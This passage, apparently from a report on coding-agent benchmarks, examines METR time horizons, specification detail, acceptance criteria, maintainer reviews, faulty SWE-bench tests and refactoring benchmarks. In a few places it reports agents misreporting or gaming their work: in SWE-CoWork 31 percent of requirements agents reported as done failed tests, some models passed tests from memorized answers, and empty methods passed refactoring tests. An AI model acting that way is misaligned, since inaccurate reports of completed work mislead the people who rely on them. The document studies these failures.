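METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this invented agent would be half an hour. One could therefore truthfully say that the agent can do two-hour tasks or half-hour tasks, depending on how often it has to succeed. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

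The horizon depends less on the task mix than an ordinary score does. Adding 50 five-minute tasks to a benchmark would raise nearly every agent's score but would hardly move the point where the curve crosses 50 percent, as long as the curve fits the data well. There is some evidence for this. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the estimates shifted somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

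The 2025 paper found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's later fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Metavert notes that METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 before correcting a mistake in its statistical model.

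Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agents succeeded on so many tasks that too few hard ones remained to show where the curve crossed 50 percent. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A horizon of several days from that set of tasks depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

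### Whose hours, and which tasks

Labeling a task by its duration instead of as "medium difficulty" still leaves the label dependent on who does the work. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities, but they are new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and acknowledges that its times are probably longer than those of professionals who do equivalent work every day.

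For the town library's overdue notices, METR's method would record a time closer to the hour a newcomer needs than to the five minutes the library's own programmer needs. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore handle much less than a day's work for people who know the system well, so a reader who pictures their own staff would overestimate the agent's ability.

Other features of the timing could deflate the horizon. METR averages the times of successful attempts only. If only the fastest contractors finish a very hard task, its recorded time will be shorter than most professionals would need, and the horizon will be too low. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Cotra points out that this happens more often with long tasks, which are also the scarcest, so the times that matter most for the strongest models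 are the least certain.

METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so that the test is fair to both people and agents. Most programming jobs, by contrast, depend on earlier conversations and on knowledge that nobody wrote down. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

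People tend to leave out these limits when they share the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople reposting the chart of rising horizons, often as evidence that AI may soon replace much of knowledge work. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

METR has since added harder and less tidy work. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found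 none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, some abilities that a program can check kept improving exponentially.

### Tasks of the same length

Even among the tidy tasks, length only roughly predicts whether an agent will succeed. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "A 50 percent chance" is misleading for a user whose task is among the consistent failures, because trying again won't help.

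OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives similar evidence from inside the company. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Over six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

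A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

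OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over that period, so the rise does not isolate a change in ability. The mix of tasks can change even within a single time band. If researchers had learned which two-hour jobs the agents do well, the rate would have risen even with no better model, but if they had started assigning harder ones, the rise would understate the improvement.

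Success rates differed more between kinds of work than between the two time bands. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Task length could still explain part of that gap, since checking on a training run may be quicker than writing serving code, but a rough calculation suggests it doesn't explain all of it. In October there were about 1.2 failures for every success on two-to-four-hour tasks and about 1.9 on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so doubling the length multiplied this ratio by about 1.6. For serving code the ratio was 3, about 11 times the ratio for monitoring. At 1.6 per doubling, the typical serving task would have to take about 40 times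 as long as the typical monitoring task for length alone to explain the gap, or a full working week for every hour. Some pairs of tasks may differ that much, but it seems unlikely for the two categories as a whole. The 1.6 comes from only two time bands, so the 40 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

News coverage made the labels vaguer. The full headline of Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) includes the claim that agents "stumble on core software engineering". The work behind that label was code for serving large AI models, which few programmers ever write. A reader who writes ordinary business software could conclude that agents fail at three quarters of that work, but OpenAI did not test them on it.

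*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same OpenAI data to argue that METR-style horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. For matched models, the horizon extrapolated from METR's measure is 33 times the one Naam finds in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. Naam attributes the difference largely to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over the messier tasks of real work.

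METR's findings on messy tasks support Naam's explanation, but the figure of 33 also reflects other differences. METR's side of the comparison is extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's side uses estimated human times and counts a task as failed if anyone has to step in. The choice of an 80 percent success rate matters too. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October bands would give a task length of a little over two hours at 50 percent success and about a quarter of an hour at 80 percent. A company could cite either figure as the length of task its agents can handle, though the first is about eight times the second.

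### What makes a programming task hard

Task difficulty was already a problem in studies of human programmers before coding agents became common. Researchers often test a new programming tool by asking people to fix a bug or add a feature with it, and the result depends on how hard the task is. In *Too Simple?* (2023), Rein, Beckmann and colleagues found that such studies seldom use or define the idea of task complexity. One study of a tool for building Android apps, for example, described the app and the feature participants had to add, but not the size of the existing program or of an ideal patch.

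Rein and colleagues separate complexity from difficulty. Complexity comes from the task itself, while difficulty is the effort a particular person experiences, which also depends on what that person knows. Human completion time combines the two, so METR's numbers depend on which people it times.

Rein and colleagues collected the factors that make a maintenance task complex from 62 publications and grouped them by source: the task description, the software, the route from the visible failure to its cause (or, for a new feature, to where it belongs), the patch, and the programmer's tools. A task can be complex in one respect and simple in another. The library's time-zone bug needs only a one-line patch, but the route to its cause is long and obscure. A new page for renewing loans might take as many hours because the patch is long, although everyone knows where it goes. Sorting by duration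 would put both tasks in the same band, even though an agent that writes code quickly but searches badly could succeed at the second and fail at the first.

In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) studied one of these sources of complexity, the task description. They rewrote each of a set of small programming tasks in 18 ways, varying the wording and the amount of information, and gave the versions to five language models. They then estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the same set of answers to estimate both how hard the questions are and how able the test-takers are. An ordinary score gives the same weight to a task that every model solves and a task that only one solves, while item response theory accounts for that difference.

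Two of the researchers' examples show how misleading a single wording can be about a task's difficulty. One task was to write a function that produces a database query for people within an age range. All five models succeeded with the original wording, which included an example that nearly gave away the answer. Without that example the task was hard, with an estimated difficulty of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other task was to check whether a list of numbers was in order and reject it if it contained "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". All five models failed. They did better when the researchers changed the condition to a number that "appears more than twice", and across all the wordings the task's estimated difficulty was only 0.17.

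Human developers rated the database task 3 out of 6 and the sorting task 4 out of 6, the opposite order from the models. Human judgements of difficulty, like the ones behind SWE-bench Verified's time bands, may group tasks into levels that don't match what is hard for a model. The models were GPT-3.5 and four small open ones, and current models would probably handle either wording. On larger tasks, though, a request can still reveal the answer or leave the condition unclear, which moves the task to a different difficulty level without changing the code that has to be written.

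## What the agent is told and what counts as finished

Tambon and colleagues reworded small programming exercises. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to bug fixes and new features in large repositories. It changed only the specification and kept the code, the reference patch and the tests the same.

### What people leave out of a request

To see how people write to coding agents, Kim and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions in which developers worked with an agent. They took the first message of each session and kept the 718 that asked for programming work. They compared these with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder tasks from larger repositories.

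GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of every request into categories. Bug-fix requests had five: the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the failure, the environment (such as the operating system), and anything else, such as a link or a date. Feature requests had three: the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else.

Eighty-eight percent of the real requests described only the failure or the feature, sometimes with a few miscellaneous details, compared with only 7 percent of the benchmark descriptions. About 5 percent of the real requests stated the desired behaviour or the motivation.

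A librarian might type "overdue notices are going out on the due date, fix it." A benchmark issue would probably add that the notices should go out a day later. Without that detail, an agent could reasonably keep the timing and reword the notice as a reminder that the book is due today. The library might like that change, but the patch would fail a test that checks that no notice goes out on day 21, the due date.

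For their experiment, Kim and colleagues selected 381 tasks, 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests, whose original descriptions contained every kind of information. They trimmed each description so that, across the whole set, each kind of information appeared as often as it did in the real requests, then had a language model rewrite the remaining text in a casual style. Seven models attempted both versions of each task three times, all using the same agent software.

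Every model resolved fewer tasks when given the short requests instead of the full descriptions, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9 to 45.9 percent and MiniMax M3 from 34.1 to 30.1. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place with the full descriptions to second with the short ones, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task.

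With four of the models, Kim and colleagues also removed the information step by step to see which parts mattered.

| Change to the request | Average change in resolve rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Bug fix: casual style, same information | 0.0 |
| Bug fix: miscellaneous details, environment and reproduction steps removed | −1.8 |
| Bug fix: desired behaviour removed as well | a further −8.0 |
| Feature: casual style, same information | −1.8 |
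| Feature: motivation removed | −3.4 |

The desired behaviour mattered for all four models. Removing the motivation caused a statistically significant loss for only one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A feature request already describes what the software should do, which may be why it loses less. Reproduction steps and environment details can be essential for a particular bug, but on average they made no clear difference.

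Readers cannot correct other benchmark scores by simply subtracting the 6.4 points. Kim and colleagues chose issues with every kind of information, so these tasks had more information to lose than a typical benchmark issue, which already lacks some. The original tests also still checked for behaviour that the shortened request no longer mentioned. A real user could accept a different solution, or reply "no, send it the day after", but the agents got only one message. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

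Other benchmarks tell the agent a great deal. FeatureBench describes the interface of the code the agent has to write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses requests that read like ordinary messages, and it shows a 6,008-character description from SWE-Bench Pro as an example of overspecification. A score on either kind of request can be accurate, but a team that writes one-line requests should expect an agent to do worse than its score on 6,000-character requests suggests.

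### One request or a whole conversation

In practice, many people give an agent information over several messages. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions between software engineers and the coding agent in JetBrains' editors. About half of the sessions contained one user message, and a third contained at least three.

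A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 messages into 16 types of task. Bug fixes (25.9 percent) and new features (18.9 percent) together made up less than half of the messages, but they account for 93.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The other messages included questions about how the project's code worked, plans for changes, and requests to review code, run commands or refactor. People also switched between types within a session, which might open with a feature request and continue with a question about existing behaviour, a plan and a review.

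These categories separate "bug-fix" from "debug". A "debug" message asks the agent to investigate a failure without fixing it, so most of what benchmark makers call debugging would count as "bug-fix". The exact shares are uncertain because Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check against, and three language models agreed on only 76.1 percent of the labels.

The length of real requests differed greatly between the two studies. Opening messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged 31 words. The SWE-chat requests that Kim and colleagues analysed averaged 1,427 characters, or more than 200 words of ordinary English. Pasted error messages and how requests were selected may explain some of the difference, but the users and products also differ. Slinko and colleagues examined long sessions from SWE-chat and two other public collections and found a different pattern of work in each. They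 concluded that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should say whose work they are imitating.

They also tested whether giving the information gradually makes a difference. They split the descriptions of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each, without removing any requirements, and gave four models both versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but did not consistently raise or lower the resolve rate. With three runs per condition and no significance tests, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers fixed all the messages in advance, so an agent never had to work out what to ask.

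A benchmark maker could avoid such adaptations by starting from real sessions, but few sessions can be turned into tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a benchmark that started with 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and ended with 242 tasks. An early filter removed 5,205 records without a commit. Requests for an explanation or a plan usually produce no commit, so such a filter tends to remove them, and issue-based benchmarks already lack these requests.

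### From passing tests to completing the work

The acceptance criterion can change a result as much as the specification can. Five common criteria, from least to most demanding, would require different things of an agent that fixes the library's overdue notices.

| Acceptance criterion | What the agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Pass the supplied tests | Send no notice on day 21 and one on day 22 |
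| Pass wider tests | Also print the correct due date on the reader's slip |
| Meet a rubric | Also follow the project's style, leave unrelated files alone and add a useful test |
| Satisfy a maintainer | Produce a patch that the library's programmer would merge |
| Complete the assignment | Find out everything the library wanted changed, and deliver all of it |

Wider tests would catch the patch that lengthens every loan to 22 days. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported in July 2026 that engineers named tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions as the main fault in 9.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A review by AI agents under human supervision put the share at 4.1 percent. A bad patch could pass in those tasks, but the agents being tested may have solved many of them properly, so the figures don't show how far wider tests would lower a score.

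A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that can include qualities ordinary tests don't measure. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided the criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches receive the weighted share of the criteria they meet.

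The graders use ordinary tests to check behaviour and automatic checks to find changes outside the files a patch should touch. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where those tests should fail, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem. A language model grades style and design.

In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

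Someone who only needs the program to work today might accept that patch, so a score of zero would understate the agent's ability for their purposes. A pass would overstate it for the maintainer, who has to keep working with the code.

Lu and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. If each average came from the same runs, the model scored about 87 percent on the easiest 50 tasks and 55 percent on the middle 50. The task mix therefore affects scores under a rubric too. Lu and colleagues did not publish what the same patches would have scored on tests alone, so the results do not show how much the rubric lowered the scores.

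Comparisons between FrontierCode and other benchmarks also depend on the metric. Lu and colleagues report a weighted score and a pass rate, which is the share of patches that clear every blocker. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about a later version, charts only the weighted score on the hardest 100 tasks. A patch that clears every blocker but misses some non-blockers counts fully towards the pass rate but only partly towards the weighted score. "34 percent on FrontierCode" therefore does not mean that 34 percent of the patches were fit to merge.

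### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) directly measured the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed each patch as they would a normal contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they would accept it or request changes.

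The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the models' patches passed the tests on about 56 percent of tasks, but the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21 percent, a gap of 34.9 percentage points.

Part of that gap reflects the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 reference patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 percent. That reduces the average gap to 24.2 points. With only 47 human patches, the 68 percent could easily be off by ten points, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty.

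The maintainers rejected some patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the reported problem, although these patches had passed the tests. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and submits a better version. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. The study therefore supports only the claim that about half of the test-passing patches from these models (mid-2024 to late 2025) would need more work before a maintainer accepted them. A company that planned to merge such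 patches without review would have overestimated the agents, though they might still have been useful to a company that already reviews every change.

### What an assignment adds

In most benchmarks, someone else has already decided what needs doing. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) makes that decision part of the agent's job. It has 101 assignments, each in a different repository. The agent starts with a short handoff note in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the software should do. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the note averages a little over 200 words, and the important requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues. The agent has to question them, resolve contradictions and write code that passes hidden tests.

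The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the tests that a correct change should turn from failing to passing, but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. By Cornelißen's count, GPT-6 Astra completed eight of the 101 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

Much of that gap could be simple arithmetic. An agent with a 63 percent chance of passing each of five or six independent tests would pass all of them between 6 and 10 percent of the time. Another part of the experiment suggests that arithmetic isn't the full explanation. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, it passed roughly 79 percent of the tests, about 16 points more than before. The same arithmetic predicts that it would then complete 24 to 31 percent of the assignments, but its completion rate did not change. The additional information helped mainly with assignments that still failed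 at least one test.

Some of the failures happened before the agents wrote any code. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements colleagues held, partly because agents did not return to questions that a colleague had put off. Other failures happened at the end, when 31 percent of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. This may be worse than an unfinished job for someone who relies on the agent's report, since they don't know which parts to check.

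Agents also completed few of the tasks in *Take It From Here* (2026), where they take over existing projects. With the project's full history, GPT-6 Astra fully delivered 10.8 percent of 37 requests and Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 5.4 percent. With a shorter history, filtered for relevance, the rates fell to 5.4 and 2.7 percent. The filtering did not help, but the drops amount to only one or two requests, so they are weak evidence that it did harm.

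Counting only completed assignments can understate an agent's usefulness. If an agent implements five of six requirements and a programmer can add the last in ten minutes, the agent may still have saved a day of work. If the last requirement is incompatible with how the agent implemented the other five, the programmer may have to start again. Both cases count as failures in a completion rate and as mostly successful in a rate of passed tests.

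The measurements for these criteria come from different tasks and models, so multiplying them would not give a valid estimate of how many test-passing patches would meet all the criteria.

### Tests that reject correct work

A stricter criterion usually lowers a score, but tests can also be strict about the wrong things. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they found.

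They judged 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks to have serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One task was to make a program-diagramming tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked anything.

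In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One description reported that a mathematical function missed a solution to certain equations. The human programmer had fixed that problem and two others in the same pull request, and the tests covered all three. Agents often fixed the problem they were told about but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

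The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, so treating it as the share of the whole benchmark would greatly exaggerate the problem. The figure corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

Even 82 faulty tasks can deflate a score considerably. An agent that solved every task except these would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. If none of the 372 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved was among the 82, the model resolved 89 percent of the others.

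That is probably too generous, because models sometimes pass tests they should have no fair way to pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of Django had added the option, which the model seems to have learned from public release notes during training. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce reference patches or parts of task descriptions from memory. The same tests can therefore deflate the score of a model that reasons correctly from the description and inflate the score of one that has memorized the answer.

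OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731, as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 tasks, or 34.1 percent, were judged broken. OpenAI estimated from these two results that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

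Here the percentages do refer to the whole public benchmark, although people examined only the flagged tasks. "Broken" also covers both overly strict tests and missing requirements, which deflate scores, and weak tests, which inflate them. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Without the tasks whose main fault was weak tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23 and 25 percent, close to the top of that range.

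The best score confirms that some broken tasks can still be passed. A pass rate of 80.3 percent is about 587 of 731 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Using the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Weak tests, lucky guesses about names and memorized solutions could all contribute.

METR's study and the first audit measured different things, so their results can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected patches were good enough to merge. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But a patch can fail an unfair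 test and also be wrong. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to almost 20 percent.

Some newer benchmarks try to make the tests more flexible. In FrontierCode, a language model can adjust the tests or the surrounding code to fit the names an agent chose, and Senior SWE-Bench has an agent write tests to suit each submitted solution. Lu and colleagues credit FrontierCode with an 81 percent reduction in errors compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply the figure in one place to wrong solutions that pass and in another to all misclassifications, including correct solutions that fail. A buyer worried about inflated scores and a developer whose model keeps failing unfair tests would need separate rates for the two kinds of error.

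## Refactoring: from renaming a variable to restructuring a codebase

A test can check a bug fix by failing on the old code and passing on the new code. Refactoring is harder to check because the program should do the same thing before and after, so an agent that changed nothing would pass every test that passed before. Scoring refactoring therefore also requires checking whether the structure of the code has changed as it should, and researchers disagree about how to do this.

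*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses Fowler's definition of refactoring, which is changing a program's internal structure without changing its observable behaviour. Suppose a library's program compares dates in one place for overdue notices and in another for fines. A programmer who moves the comparison into a single function that both places use has refactored the program. If the programmer also corrects the comparison, so that notices go out a day later, the commit also contains a bug fix.

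### How developers use the word

Developers often use "refactor" to describe commits that also include other kinds of work. Shi and colleagues built SWE-Bench ProMax from commits whose messages contain "refactor" but not "bug fix". They kept 170 of these as tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 tag each one with every kind of work it involved. Every task received at least two tags. The model tagged 66.5 percent of the tasks as refactoring cleanup, 65.3 percent as changes to an interface that other code uses, 43.5 percent as new features, and 41.2 percent as bug fixes.

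One of the tasks comes from PlantUML, a program that draws diagrams from text. The smallest unit of time in its project-planning charts was a day, and the commit lets users plan by the hour. Users can see that difference, so the commit does more than refactor.

Shi and colleagues regard the mixture as realistic, since restructuring often exposes hidden bugs or prepares the code for a new feature. That is a good reason to include such commits in a benchmark, but the score then measures refactoring, debugging and feature work together. The exact percentages are less certain, because they come from one model's judgement and because Shi and colleagues selected large tasks, which probably mix more kinds of work than an ordinary "refactor" commit does.

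### One rename or nine hundred

A code editor can rename a single variable everywhere, but the job is larger when the name stands for an idea that appears throughout the program. If the library decided to call its readers "members", a programmer would have to rename "reader_id", "find_reader" and "ReaderAccount", but leave "card_reader" alone because it refers to a machine.

*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports 249,000 renames in 609,000 commits to 100 Java projects. Of these renames, 57 percent occurred together with others, which the paper calls coordinated renaming. The average group had five renames in four files, but one commit had 919.

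They also surveyed 30 developers who had recently made more than five coordinated renames. The developers' times ranged from a few minutes to several weeks, with a reported average of 34 minutes. A single answer of several weeks would raise an ordinary average of 30 answers far above that, so the reported figure probably leaves out or discounts the longest jobs.

Bellur and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a commit to Apache Flink, a data-processing system. In that commit, a developer had changed "JoinHint" to "QueryHint" in the names of 24 program elements, which affected 39 files. Given only the initial rename, Claude Code renamed six of the 24 elements and reached four of the 39 files.

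The developer had deliberately left public methods such as "getAllJoinHints" unchanged. An agent that knows only the old and new names cannot reliably predict that choice. Bellur and colleagues' tool, CoRenameAgent, suggests renames one file at a time and adjusts its plan when the developer rejects a suggestion. It renamed 19 of the 24 elements correctly. The comparison is unequal because the tool received feedback that Claude Code did not, but it suggests that some of the difficulty was learning what the developer wanted.

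### Four benchmarks with the same label

Benchmark makers use "refactoring" for very different jobs. Xu and colleagues collected 1,099 changes to methods in 18 Java projects, while Shi and colleagues looked for changes that span many files. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had software engineers write 70 refactoring tasks for existing repositories. For *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) chose 60 tasks in which the new code must also run faster.

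| Benchmark | Size of the tasks | Required besides unchanged behaviour | Best score | Model | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor | Usually one method | The exact transformation requested | 75.5% | GPT-5.1-Codex | February 2026 |
| SWE Atlas, refactoring tasks | 35 to 2,073 changed lines | A rubric on structure and cleanup | 48.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 11.5 files and 262 lines on average | Tests for the refactored version | 41.2% | GPT-5.2 | August 2026 |
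| FrontierRefactor | Code of 18 to 48,000 lines | A measurable speed-up | 40.0% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Autumn 2026 |

AI companies have since replaced the models in the first three rows, so those scores probably understate what newer models can do. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the Claude Opus models from version 4.1 (August 2025) to version 4.7 (April 2026) on 30 of their refactoring tasks, and the resolve rate rose with each release.

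GPT-5.1-Codex scored 75.5 percent on SWE-Refactor by completing 151 of 200 sampled tasks. For each task, the agent received the name of a method and the transformation to apply. The simpler tasks involve a single step, such as turning part of a long method into a separate one or moving a method to another class. Compound tasks combine two steps. The agent completed 82.6 percent of the single-step tasks but only 39.4 percent of the compound ones. The overall score is high because five sixths of the sampled tasks were single-step.

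To count as a success, the new code must compile and pass the project's tests. RefactoringMiner, a program that recognises refactorings by comparing two versions of the code, must also find the requested transformation. This check is useful because agents can sometimes pass tests without doing the work; in an earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Xu and colleagues found empty methods that had passed. But the check also rejects patches that improve the code in a different way. Most of GPT-5.1-Codex's failures were incomplete or alternative transformations, and a maintainer might have accepted some of the alternatives.

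SWE-Refactor contains no changes to the structure of whole classes, and SWE-Bench ProMax leaves out small jobs. Shi and colleagues started with 29,782 commits and discarded any they could not build a working environment for. They then removed tasks that involved only one file, too few changed lines or an overly simple pattern. They also rewrote the descriptions and removed unfair tests. The best score of 41.2 percent therefore applies to large refactorings with careful instructions, and is of little use for judging how well AI can tidy a single file.

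The score also depends on the agent's software. GPT-5.2 resolved 41.2 percent of the tasks with OpenHands, which gives the model a fairly rich set of tools, but 21.8 percent with the much simpler mini-swe-agent. Either figure would be accurate in a headline that named only the model.

Agents often failed because they stopped too early. About a tenth of the human reference patches changed more than 20 files, while only a tenth of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed more than about 10. According to Shi and colleagues, the agents often edited the central files correctly but did not update the other places that needed the change.

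The number of files can still exaggerate the size of a job. The flight-software task changed 244 files but added only 591 lines and removed 514. That is about four and a half changed lines per file, many of them presumably the same edit repeated. The PlantUML task changed only 94 files, but it changed about 40 lines per file.

Raghavendra and colleagues saw something similar. Agents did worse as the reference patches grew, but slightly better again on tasks above 571 lines, many of which were mass renames. A mass rename may be easy when the request lists the names to change. In the Apache Flink example, the agent had to work out the list itself.

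SWE Atlas also shows how much the acceptance criterion matters for refactoring. Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model they compared would pass 60 to 80 percent of the tasks if only the tests counted. Under the full criterion, a language model also uses a rubric to check that the agent made the requested structural changes, removed code that was no longer needed and avoided listed mistakes. On this criterion, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 percent and GPT-5.4 44.3 percent, each in its own company's agent software. With only 70 tasks, that difference is too small to show which is better.

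In one task, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method in k6, a tool for testing how websites cope with heavy traffic. It also had instructions to delete one of the old methods and two stored values. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left all the old code in place, and the new method it added failed a test. Even if that method had worked, the next programmer would have had to work out which of two ways of doing the same thing to use.

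### The same commits with a detailed or a vague request

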